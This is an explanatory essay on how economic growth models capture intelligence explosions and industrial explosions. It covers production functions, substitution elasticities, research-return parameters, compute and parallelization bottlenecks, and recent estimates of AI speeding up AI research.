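# Modelling an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion together: what economic growth models can and cannot capture

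## The two explosions and how growth models work

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, producing better AI that does the research faster. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories, robots and power plants build more of themselves. Economists and AI researchers study both with growth models, small systems of equations that describe how an economy's output changes as it accumulates machines and improves its technology. Economists built the core of these models to explain why rich countries have grown at a steady pace for more than a century. Researchers now use similar equations to study economies in which machines can do the work of people.

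The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument establishes this feedback loop but not how strong it is. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the wider term recursive self-improvement for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including those whose gains soon die out.

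Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the industrial counterpart in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, published by the research organisation Forethought. In their account, a whole set of factories can reproduce by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, without any single robot having to copy itself. This doesn't happen today mostly because industry can manufacture more lathes but not more workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share of income in British production and construction at around 50%, and treats human labour as the main bottleneck that robots and AI would remove.

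### Why the two loops need a joint model

AI research runs on chips and electricity, so it depends on factories and power plants. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. Building more chips includes everything from mining the raw materials to constructing and running the plants, which makes it an industrial explosion within one industry. Training a leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a new chip plant takes years. If software improvements alone cannot sustain the feedback loop, AI progress has to wait for the slower improvements in chip technology and production.

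Factories in turn depend on research, since better technology lets the same machines make more machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones show how important this link is by dividing all tasks into cognitive and physical ones and letting AI's productivity at the cognitive ones go to infinity. If production still requires physical tasks, the direct effect on output could be modest. Output keeps rising with AI's productivity only if the AI also finds ways to raise productivity at physical tasks, and they concede that their equation for this may well be wrong.

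Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly at first, because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. On the note's rough figures, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A modeller can therefore hold industry fixed and study the AI loop by itself for a while. But some research has to wait for physical infrastructure for experiments, and a growing industry would eventually supply AI with much more energy and computing power.

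### The parts of a growth model

A basic growth model needs some inputs, a formula that turns them into output, and rules for how the inputs and the technology change. The usual inputs are capital K (machines, buildings, infrastructure) and labour L, and some models add land or energy. The formula is the production function. Capital follows a simple bookkeeping rule:

change in K = sY − δK

Here Y is output, s is the share of output that the economy invests, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Technology, A, improves either at a rate the modeller picks or in response to research effort. For each year in turn, a computer can then calculate output, add investment to capital, subtract the wear, and update technology.

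The most common production function is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling machines alone multiplies it by only 2^α. The exponent α equals capital's share of income, which is about one third in modern economies, so doubling machines alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

Cobb-Douglas quietly fixes something that matters a lot for AI, namely how easily machines can stand in for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, σ is the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker. Cobb-Douglas sets σ to exactly 1. The constant-elasticity form (CES for short) lets the modeller choose it:

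Y = A [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets the relative importance of machines. An illustrative calculation shows what σ does. Hold the workforce and technology at 1, set a to one half, and add machines:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 |
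| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however many machines are added, because the workers limit it. At 1 there is no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in machines only about triples output. At 2 the last tenfold increase multiplies output by nearly nine, and by then workers barely limit it. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

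In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1 or lower, based on a review of published estimates. Those estimates come from machines that firms could buy, so they don't show what the elasticity would be for AI and robots able to do almost any job, which is the survey's central question.

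### Why growth has stayed near 2% a year

Consider an economy that produces 100 a year with machines worth 400. It invests a fifth of its output, which is 20, and loses 5% of its machines to wear, which is also 20, so the stock stays constant. If the machines doubled to 800 overnight while the workforce and technology stayed the same, output would rise to 126 and investment to about 25, but wear would rise to 40, so the stock would shrink back towards 400. A higher investment rate would let the economy settle at a higher level of output, but growth would then stop again.

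The standard explanation of why machines alone have not produced lasting growth is that an economy can use its output to make more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. New ideas sustain growth despite these diminishing returns. If technology improves at a rate g, output per worker in the Cobb-Douglas model of Aghion and colleagues grows in the long run at g/(1 − α). This rate is higher than g because the economy turns part of the extra output from better technology into machines. With α at one third, technological progress of 1.33% a year gives growth of 2%.

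Trammell and Korinek describe the same history in terms of workers. Since the Industrial Revolution, they say, developed countries have improved the technology that makes labour more productive by about 2% a year. Inventors had good reason to work on this technology, since labour was the scarce input. In an earlier version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek note that global growth was close to zero before the Industrial Revolution. The modern pattern of steady growth in output per person, with labour taking a roughly constant share of income, is known as the Kaldor facts, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor.

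However, the number of researchers has grown enormously over the past century, while technology has improved at a roughly steady pace. One explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so growth continues only as long as research effort keeps growing. Another is that research has a speed limit, for example because experiments have to be done one after another, so extra researchers hardly help. The historical record fits both explanations, but they lead to very different expectations about AI. Millions of artificial researchers would help much more if the constraint is a shortage of research labour than if it is a speed limit.

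Slow overall improvement in technology also hides big differences between machines and people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, break down past US growth task by task. In their preliminary estimates, the productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general technology combined. They conclude that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. New ideas can still explain growth on this account, but many of them are embodied in machines.

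### Exponential growth, superexponential growth and singularities

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant. The doubling time then follows from the rate:

doubling time in years = 0.693 / continuous growth rate

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and a continuous rate compounds at every instant. At 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At such low rates, the continuous rate almost equals the year-on-year percentage in official statistics, but at high rates the two differ substantially. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which is a continuous rate of 69% and a year-on-year rate of 100%.

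Growth is superexponential when the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year, triple them in the second, and so on, because they keep getting better at making robots. A singularity is a more extreme case in which the variable reaches infinity at a definite date.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
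| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Superexponential, no singularity | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Singularity in year 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |

The bottom row follows the formula 5/(5 − t), where t is the year. It lags far behind the other two rows for four years. Unlike in the other rows, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (2.5 years, then 1.25, then 0.625), so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. In the middle row, the yearly multiple keeps rising, but the total after any number of years is still finite. Aghion and colleagues call the middle case a Type I growth explosion and the bottom case a Type II.

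Many models can't produce the middle case at all, and Ord traces this to a habit of notation. Economists usually write the feedback loop as

rate of change of A = k A^r

With r equal to 1 this gives exponential growth, and with r even slightly above 1 it gives a singularity, with nothing in between. But if the rate of change is A log(A) instead, growth is superexponential and continues forever without reaching infinity. So a model may predict a singularity partly because of the formula its author happened to choose. Ord tells the cases apart by adding up the time needed for every small step in A, all the way to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a singularity.

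Ord also considers what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. A singularity requires this time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training a new model or building a new factory always takes some minimum time, there can be no singularity, however large the improvement in each round.

Even where the equations have a singularity, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something outside the model, such as a physical limit, makes growth depart from the curve before the date of the singularity. Until then, the curve may still describe reality well, possibly across many orders of magnitude.

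Authors use "explosive" in two senses, which causes confusion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls growth explosive when feedback loops overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, so that growth accelerates. Other authors mean growth above some high threshold. An economy that grows at a constant 40% a year meets only the threshold definition, while one whose growth rises from 2.0% to 2.1% to 2.3% meets only the first. From here on, explosive growth means output growth of 30% a year or more, and superexponential growth means growth whose rate is rising.

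### The main families of models

One-sector models, like most of those that Trammell and Korinek survey, treat the economy as if it made a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines. They are easy to solve and show clearly which assumption drives a result, but they leave out individual industries such as steel and electricity. Research-network models divide technology into fields such as software and chips, and let progress in one field help the others. Davidson and colleagues add a loop in which higher output funds more research. Input-output models start from official tables of what each industry buys from the others. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines US tables for 398 sectors with data on equipment and wear to find the fastest the economy could grow with current production methods if it reinvested everything. In simulations with optimising investors,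 such as GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, investors choose the investment share s by weighing future returns against consumption today, whereas in simpler models the modeller fixes it.

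## What happens when machines replace workers in production

Take the Cobb-Douglas economy, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), and keep technology and the workforce fixed. Now suppose that firms can buy robots and AI systems able to do everything a worker does. Trammell and Korinek represent this by splitting capital in two. A share z remains ordinary equipment, and firms turn the rest into robots:

Y = A (zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

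Here θ is the number of workers that one unit of robot capital replaces, so a robot equal to one worker costs 1/θ. As capital accumulates, the human workforce L becomes negligible next to the robots. Firms then do best to keep a fraction α of their capital as equipment and 1 − α as robots, which is one third and two thirds if α is one third. Both brackets now grow in proportion to K, and since K^α × K^(1−α) = K, the whole formula collapses to

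Y = K/v

where v is the amount of capital per unit of annual output. Doubling the machines now doubles output, because the machines include the workers. In a one-good economy 1/v also has a concrete meaning, which is how many machines a machine can build per year.

Putting this into the bookkeeping rule for capital gives the growth rate:

growth rate = s/v − δ

The table shows some illustrative values, with 5% of capital wearing out each year.

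| Capital per unit of output (v) | Share of output saved (s) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 3 | 50% | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| 1.5 | 100% | 62% | 1.4 years |

Growth in the first row is no faster than it is today. Full automation removes the constraint on capital accumulation, but the growth rate still depends on how much the economy saves and how productive its machines are. With v at 3, even an economy that consumed nothing would grow at just under 30% a year. With saving at 20%, reaching 30% would require v to be below 0.57, so machines would have to produce output equal to their own value about every seven months.

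### Why the same saving runs out when labour is fixed

Two hypothetical economies, one automated and one with a fixed workforce, each start with capital of 300 and output of 100, and save 20% of output. In the first year, each invests 20 and loses 15 to wear, so its capital grows by 5, or 1.7%. Output also grows by 1.7% in the automated economy, but diminishing returns limit output growth to about 0.6% in the fixed-workforce economy. The automated economy keeps growing, and its output reaches about 520 after a century. The fixed-workforce economy stops growing once wear catches up with investment, with capital at about 462 and output at 115. Even if it saved everything, its output would never exceed about 258.

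However, the growth rate, s/v − δ, doesn't depend on how many machines there already are. A thousand times as many machines build a thousand times as many new ones, so the stock grows by the same percentage. Machines copying themselves therefore produce steady exponential growth, at a rate that may be very high but doesn't rise. For the rate to rise, the economy has to save more, its machines have to last longer, or v has to fall.

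Better technology lowers v. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, with α at one third, the cost of robots would have to fall by a factor of about 2.8 to bring v from 3 down to 1.5. If the productivity of machines instead improved by a steady 2% a year, an economy saving 20% of its output would grow at 1.7% at first, 8% after 35 years and 22% after 70. This growth is superexponential but has no singularity. It accelerates because the technology improves, and the machines' self-copying only turns that improvement into a higher growth rate.

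Firms may start buying robots even if robots never get cheaper. With α at one third, a robot that replaces one worker becomes worth buying once it costs less than twice as much as the equipment an average worker uses. If that equipment is worth $400,000, the threshold is $800,000. As an economy gets richer, equipment per worker and wages both rise, so the threshold rises. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if a machine able to do all work can be built at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make building it profitable.

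### Hanson's calculation and Nordhaus's tests

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put numbers on a similar economy. He assumed a Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for all other capital. These add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, which he chose as a conservative assumption. His long-run growth rate is

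growth = (g + 0.25n + 0.02p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

where g is general technological progress (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, a halving every two years). This gives 4.3% a year, close to the growth of the world economy at the time. Once computers can do any job, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers:

growth = (g + 0.27p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

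This gives growth of 45% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. If jobs worth 5% of output stayed with humans, the doubling time would be 27 months.

Almost all of this increase comes from falling computer prices. If p is zero, the second formula gives growth of 1%/0.23, or about 4.3%, which is no more than before automation. Since Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, making more copies of the machines cannot sustain growth in his model without continued progress. Automation raises growth because it applies the very fast progress in computing to a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth.

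He also tried a version in which technology improves with accumulated production experience. There, lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there was no steady growth rate. In his main model, the same change shortened the doubling time only to 14 years. Growth therefore speeds up far more when technology responds to output, but the result depends on the third decimal place of a parameter that nobody can measure that precisely.

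Hanson let machines replace workers perfectly. William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, studied a weaker condition, in which information technology substitutes for labour fairly well but not perfectly. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* quotes a simulation from the paper with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a constant workforce, and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, because output gradually comes to depend on capital alone, which keeps improving. If machines and workers start with equal shares of income, a hundredfold increase in effective machines would raise the machines' share only to about 72% at this elasticity.

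This slow build-up makes the hypothesis testable, since an economy on such a path should show early signs of it. Nordhaus derived six such predictions, and according to Hanson's post the data contradicted four of them. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour remain gross complements, growth is not rising, information technology is not taking over the capital stock, and capital's share of income has risen only modestly, for reasons that have little to do with AI. One of the two repeated the analysis with data to 2025 and reached the same conclusions. He also looked at the supply chains for robots and computers, and found little evidence that machines are driving their own expansion. These tests are good evidence that the process has not begun, but they, like the published estimates of the elasticity, are much weaker evidence about the effects of AI that can do nearly all jobs.

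### Automating production compared with automating research

Trammell and Korinek's main conclusion is that automating production alone would raise growth sharply under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. If production still requires workers, only better technology can raise output per worker, and better technology gets harder to find. They use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). That makes the economy 26% richer, so it can afford 26% more machines for research, but these raise technology by only another 8%, and the next round adds less than 3%. The gains die out if the population is constant, and if it is growing, automating research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to a half.

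They don't regard this as settled. Research done by AI may face weaker diminishing returns than human research, in which case automating research alone could have more extreme effects than any described in this section. Automated researchers could also invent the robots that automate production, so even a temporary burst of research could have permanent effects.

Where machines substitute well for workers throughout the economy, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still rise or fall, since a tiny share of an enormous output can be a large amount. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do well, the growing stock of machines makes people's work more valuable. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate or can even fall, because investors move capital out of the tools that people use and into robots. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, with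 α at one third, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robots do.

In another case, machines make more machines but consumer goods still require people. If consumption follows a Cobb-Douglas formula with α at one third, a machine stock growing at 12% a year raises consumption by only about 4% a year, and labour keeps its usual share of income in that sector. Trammell and Korinek treat this as an edge case, but it shows that an economy could have an industrial explosion with much slower growth in consumption.

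### Could this lead to growth of 30% a year?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turned these models into an argument that growth of 30% a year is a realistic prospect. They reviewed three arguments for it and nine against, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments is the one-sector model with no technological progress at all. The economy divides its investment between AI workers and ordinary capital, and they ask how cheap an AI worker has to be. Using US figures ($70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers), they find that growth passes 30% if

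cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit on the cost of an AI worker is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost by dividing a figure for the human brain, 10^15 calculations per second, by the calculations per second that a dollar of computer hardware delivers. This also came to about $15,000, so the condition is only just met. In the formula s/v − δ, AI workers at this cost would bring v down to about 0.67 (Erdil and Besiroglu treat wear as negligible).

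The weak point is the cost of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if the brain performs ten times as many calculations as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Their formula would then require the economy to save all its output. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, although they mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83%. They also say that if equipment wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double from 20% to 40%. On the other hand, they expect hardware to keep getting cheaper and think AI could use computing power more efficiently than the brain does. I think the calculation is best read as showing that 30% growth requires AI workers that cost much less than the equipment people work with now, but no exotic assumptions.

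In *The limits to (explosive) growth*, Samuel Hammond objected that this pushes a toy model far outside the range where anyone has tested it. Output is proportional to capital only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth that relies on accumulation alone, and if it is slightly higher, growth keeps accelerating toward infinite output. Economists have estimated returns to scale only in economies like today's, and Hammond sees no good reason to expect those estimates to hold in an economy full of artificial workers. He also doubts that demand would keep up, since people ultimately have to consume what the machines make. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine a sustained 30% a year.

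Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, recommends Hammond's essay and quotes the economist Matt Clancy making a similar point. Clancy argues that a model's simplifications do little harm in the setting it was designed for, but that the further economists move from that setting, the more likely one of those simplifications is to matter. Rinehart adds that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity.

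Trammell and Korinek's work contains an answer to the knife-edge part of the objection. If land, which is in fixed supply, receives 5% of income after automation, the exponent on capital is 0.95, and capital accumulation alone cannot sustain growth, as Hammond says. But long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus the exponent, so progress of 1.33% a year, which supports 2% growth today, would support almost 27%. An exponent slightly below 1 therefore reduces growth much less than the phrase "knife edge" suggests.

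The time this takes is a bigger problem. With saving at 20%, wear at 5% and v starting at 3, growth in this example would begin at about 3% a year and reach only about 14% after a century. Explosive growth would arrive sooner only if, early on, cheap robots lowered v or much higher saving raised investment.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede the broader point about extrapolation and cite it as a reason not to be confident in their even odds. As for delays, they calculate that spreading investment over a few years lowers the growth rate only slightly, though this accounts better for the time needed to build AI workers than for the time firms need to reorganise. As for demand, they point out that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new products.

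The rest of Hammond's objection concerns v, the ratio of capital to output. By definition, the capital stock in any economy grows at s/v − δ, so the model's real assumption is that v stays constant while the stock of machines grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold. If every new robot comes with its own equipment, materials, energy and space, there is no obvious reason for v to rise. If any of these becomes scarce, v rises and growth slows. Existing data cannot show when that would happen, because no economy has ever had so many machines.

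## How models represent automated research

The self-copying machines of the last section grow at a steady rate, and that rate rises only if technology keeps improving. Models of automated research let the machines produce the improvement. Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of change of A = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, and R is the research input: people, AI systems, laboratory equipment or some mix of these. In models of AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

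growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much a bigger research effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because some researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If λ is 1, a technology that is twice as advanced needs twice the research to keep growing at the same rate when β is 1, and eight times as much when β is 3.

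### Accelerating, steady and fading progress

Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, then lets the same chips do the work of about twice as many AI researchers, so research effort, R, rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the effect of research effort by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β, so growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β.

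The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes if the first takes 12 and λ is 1.

| β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accelerating) | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 (steady) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 (fading) | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, so the equation has a singularity. In the bottom row, the technology never stops improving, but five doublings take 31 years. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, since β is above zero in each. This is therefore an objection to an intelligence explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the research effort.

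Many AI researchers report a "return to research" r instead of β. The two are related by

r = λ/β

When λ is 1, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time the cumulative research on it doubles. The rows of the table have r values of 2, 1 and 0.5. Progress in a single technology accelerates when r is above 1. When several technologies help improve each other and output funds more research, growth can accelerate even if none of them has an r above 1.

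### Estimating β

Estimates mostly rely on a shortcut. If a technology has grown at a steady rate, the rising research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty, so

β/λ = growth rate of research input / growth rate of the technology

The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, has doubled about every two years since 1971. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' finding that keeping up this pace now takes 18 times as much research as it did then. Over the roughly four decades of their data, transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research input only about four times. Dividing four by 21 gives a β of 0.2, or an r of 5. For the whole US economy, the same method gives a β of about 3.1, because research input had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. In both cases, the proxy for research input is research spending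 divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers.

Part of the gap between 0.2 and 3.1 comes from the units. Transistor counts rise much faster than the usefulness of a chip. If a chip's usefulness grew with the square root of its transistor count, β measured in usefulness would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. For a self-improvement loop, A should be measured so that doubling it doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Nobody has measured chips or the wider economy this way.

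The economy-wide figure may also reflect competition between firms. In an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey discussed earlier, described work by James Bessen and a coauthor which claims that ideas have not become harder to find over the last century. On their account, firms spend a growing share of their research budgets on displacing each other's products, which adds little to output. In a model that allows only for ideas getting harder to find, this would appear as a high β. Trammell isn't sure that Bessen is right.

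To estimate β for software, Erdil and Besiroglu, working with Anson Ho, studied the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well recorded. They compared its gains in playing strength with a proxy for the developers' work on proposing and testing changes. The comparison implies a β of about 1, almost exactly the dividing line between acceleration and fading. Stockfish may be a poor guide to research on AI models that take months to train, because it is a small program that anyone can test easily by having it play itself.

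Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied the shortcut to AI itself. They took algorithmic efficiency to be growing threefold a year, based on how much less computing power developers needed each year to reach a given capability. Their research input combines staff numbers with the computing power for experiments, and both grew about threefold a year, so r and β come out at 1. But they also list other published estimates of algorithmic progress, and putting these into the same formula moves the answer a long way:

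| Estimate of yearly algorithmic progress | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (initial training, small models) | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (initial training, largest models) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3× (initial training) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10× (all stages, the most recent estimate) | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The estimates of β at the bottom of the table are lower because they credit algorithms with faster progress. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they typically attribute to algorithms any improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain, including improvement from better training data. Estimates of research input are no more reliable. Companies publish headcounts but not how many employees do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what the companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported that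 the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If that growth has raised total research input much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than the table shows. The shortcut formula underestimates r when progress is speeding up, because research effort is then growing faster than steady progress would require.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more pessimistic in 2026. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, they compared AI progress with research spending and found that progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Harder-to-find ideas make an explosion less likely, but a rising cost per unit of progress only shows that β is above zero. In the accelerating row of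 the table, each doubling of the technology also needs 41% more research than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the research workforce doubles.

### Computing power for experiments

The simple loop treats research as thinking alone and leaves out the experiments AI researchers run to test their ideas, which take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. A model can include experiments by making R a combination of AI labour and experimental computing power E, for instance with the constant-elasticity formula from the first section.

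Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is possible only if AI labour can substitute for experimental computing power and AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the ceiling from the first section's table also applies to research, so extra AI labour can at most double the research input, R. Once R stops rising, each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing even when β is low.

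We don't know whether the elasticity is above or below 1. More researchers could design experiments more carefully and drop the unpromising ones early, but they would still have to run some experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and point out that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the leading models.

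Even an elasticity of exactly 1 weakens the loop considerably, based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Their measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores on many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which rough estimates suggest is equivalent to having two to four times as many AI workers. If AI labour were the only research input, that would be enough for steady or accelerating progress at a β of 1. But if experiments took half of the research budget and their computing power stayed fixed, research input would rise only by the square root of those multiples, a factor of 1.4 to 2. Progress would then slow if the number of AI workers doubled, and only just hold steady if it quadrupled.

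Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also consider a second obstacle, the months it takes to train a model from scratch. They think workarounds for both obstacles could still allow a runaway loop without more chips.

The algorithms themselves may be a further obstacle. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. If better algorithms help only in ever larger runs, capability would eventually level off on a fixed stock of chips, however good the algorithms became. Cunningham and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation, that developers looked for methods suited to larger runs because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed stock, they might have found different methods.

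### How many researchers can work at once

The research equation also implies that, for any λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even within the next ten minutes. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

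He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, P, which sets a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time:

effective research input = the smaller of R and P

Trammell's examples of P include Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. The ceiling exists partly because some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to plan their work to avoid duplication and learn from each other's results. Trammell thinks P has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been a tighter limit than the ceiling. That could change if the number of AI researchers explodes.

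What happens then depends on how fast P improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual result stands. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than research gets harder, there is an explosion, only a slower one. If it just keeps pace with the rising difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate. An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the sizes. Take the accelerating case from before, with β at 0.5, and suppose the ceiling binds from the start:

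| Rise in P with each doubling of A | First five doublings (months) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2× or more | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | after 41 months |
| 1.68× | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6 | after 75 months |
| 1.41× | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | none |

So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but it is no longer sufficient. Researchers can learn little about P from historical data if P was rarely the tighter limit, and Trammell says they have barely studied it. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

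The shift from human to AI researchers could raise P a great deal, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share their work instantly. Trammell also lists ways in which automation could speed up research without adding researchers, such as each AI developing better judgement about what to try. In the Epoch AI interview, he said that large research teams are inefficient partly because human brains communicate slowly, and that AI could remove this limit by growing into bigger integrated minds instead of more numerous ones. With a constant λ, the standard equation would then underestimate research progress.

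### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. With r at 1, it would be if each extra point on the capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 index points of progress since early 2025, this comes to 9% per point. They say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period, though it seems to be getting stronger.

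This conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and r is therefore 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the same 9% would exceed it. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve.

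METR examined that link more closely inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct evidence so far. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

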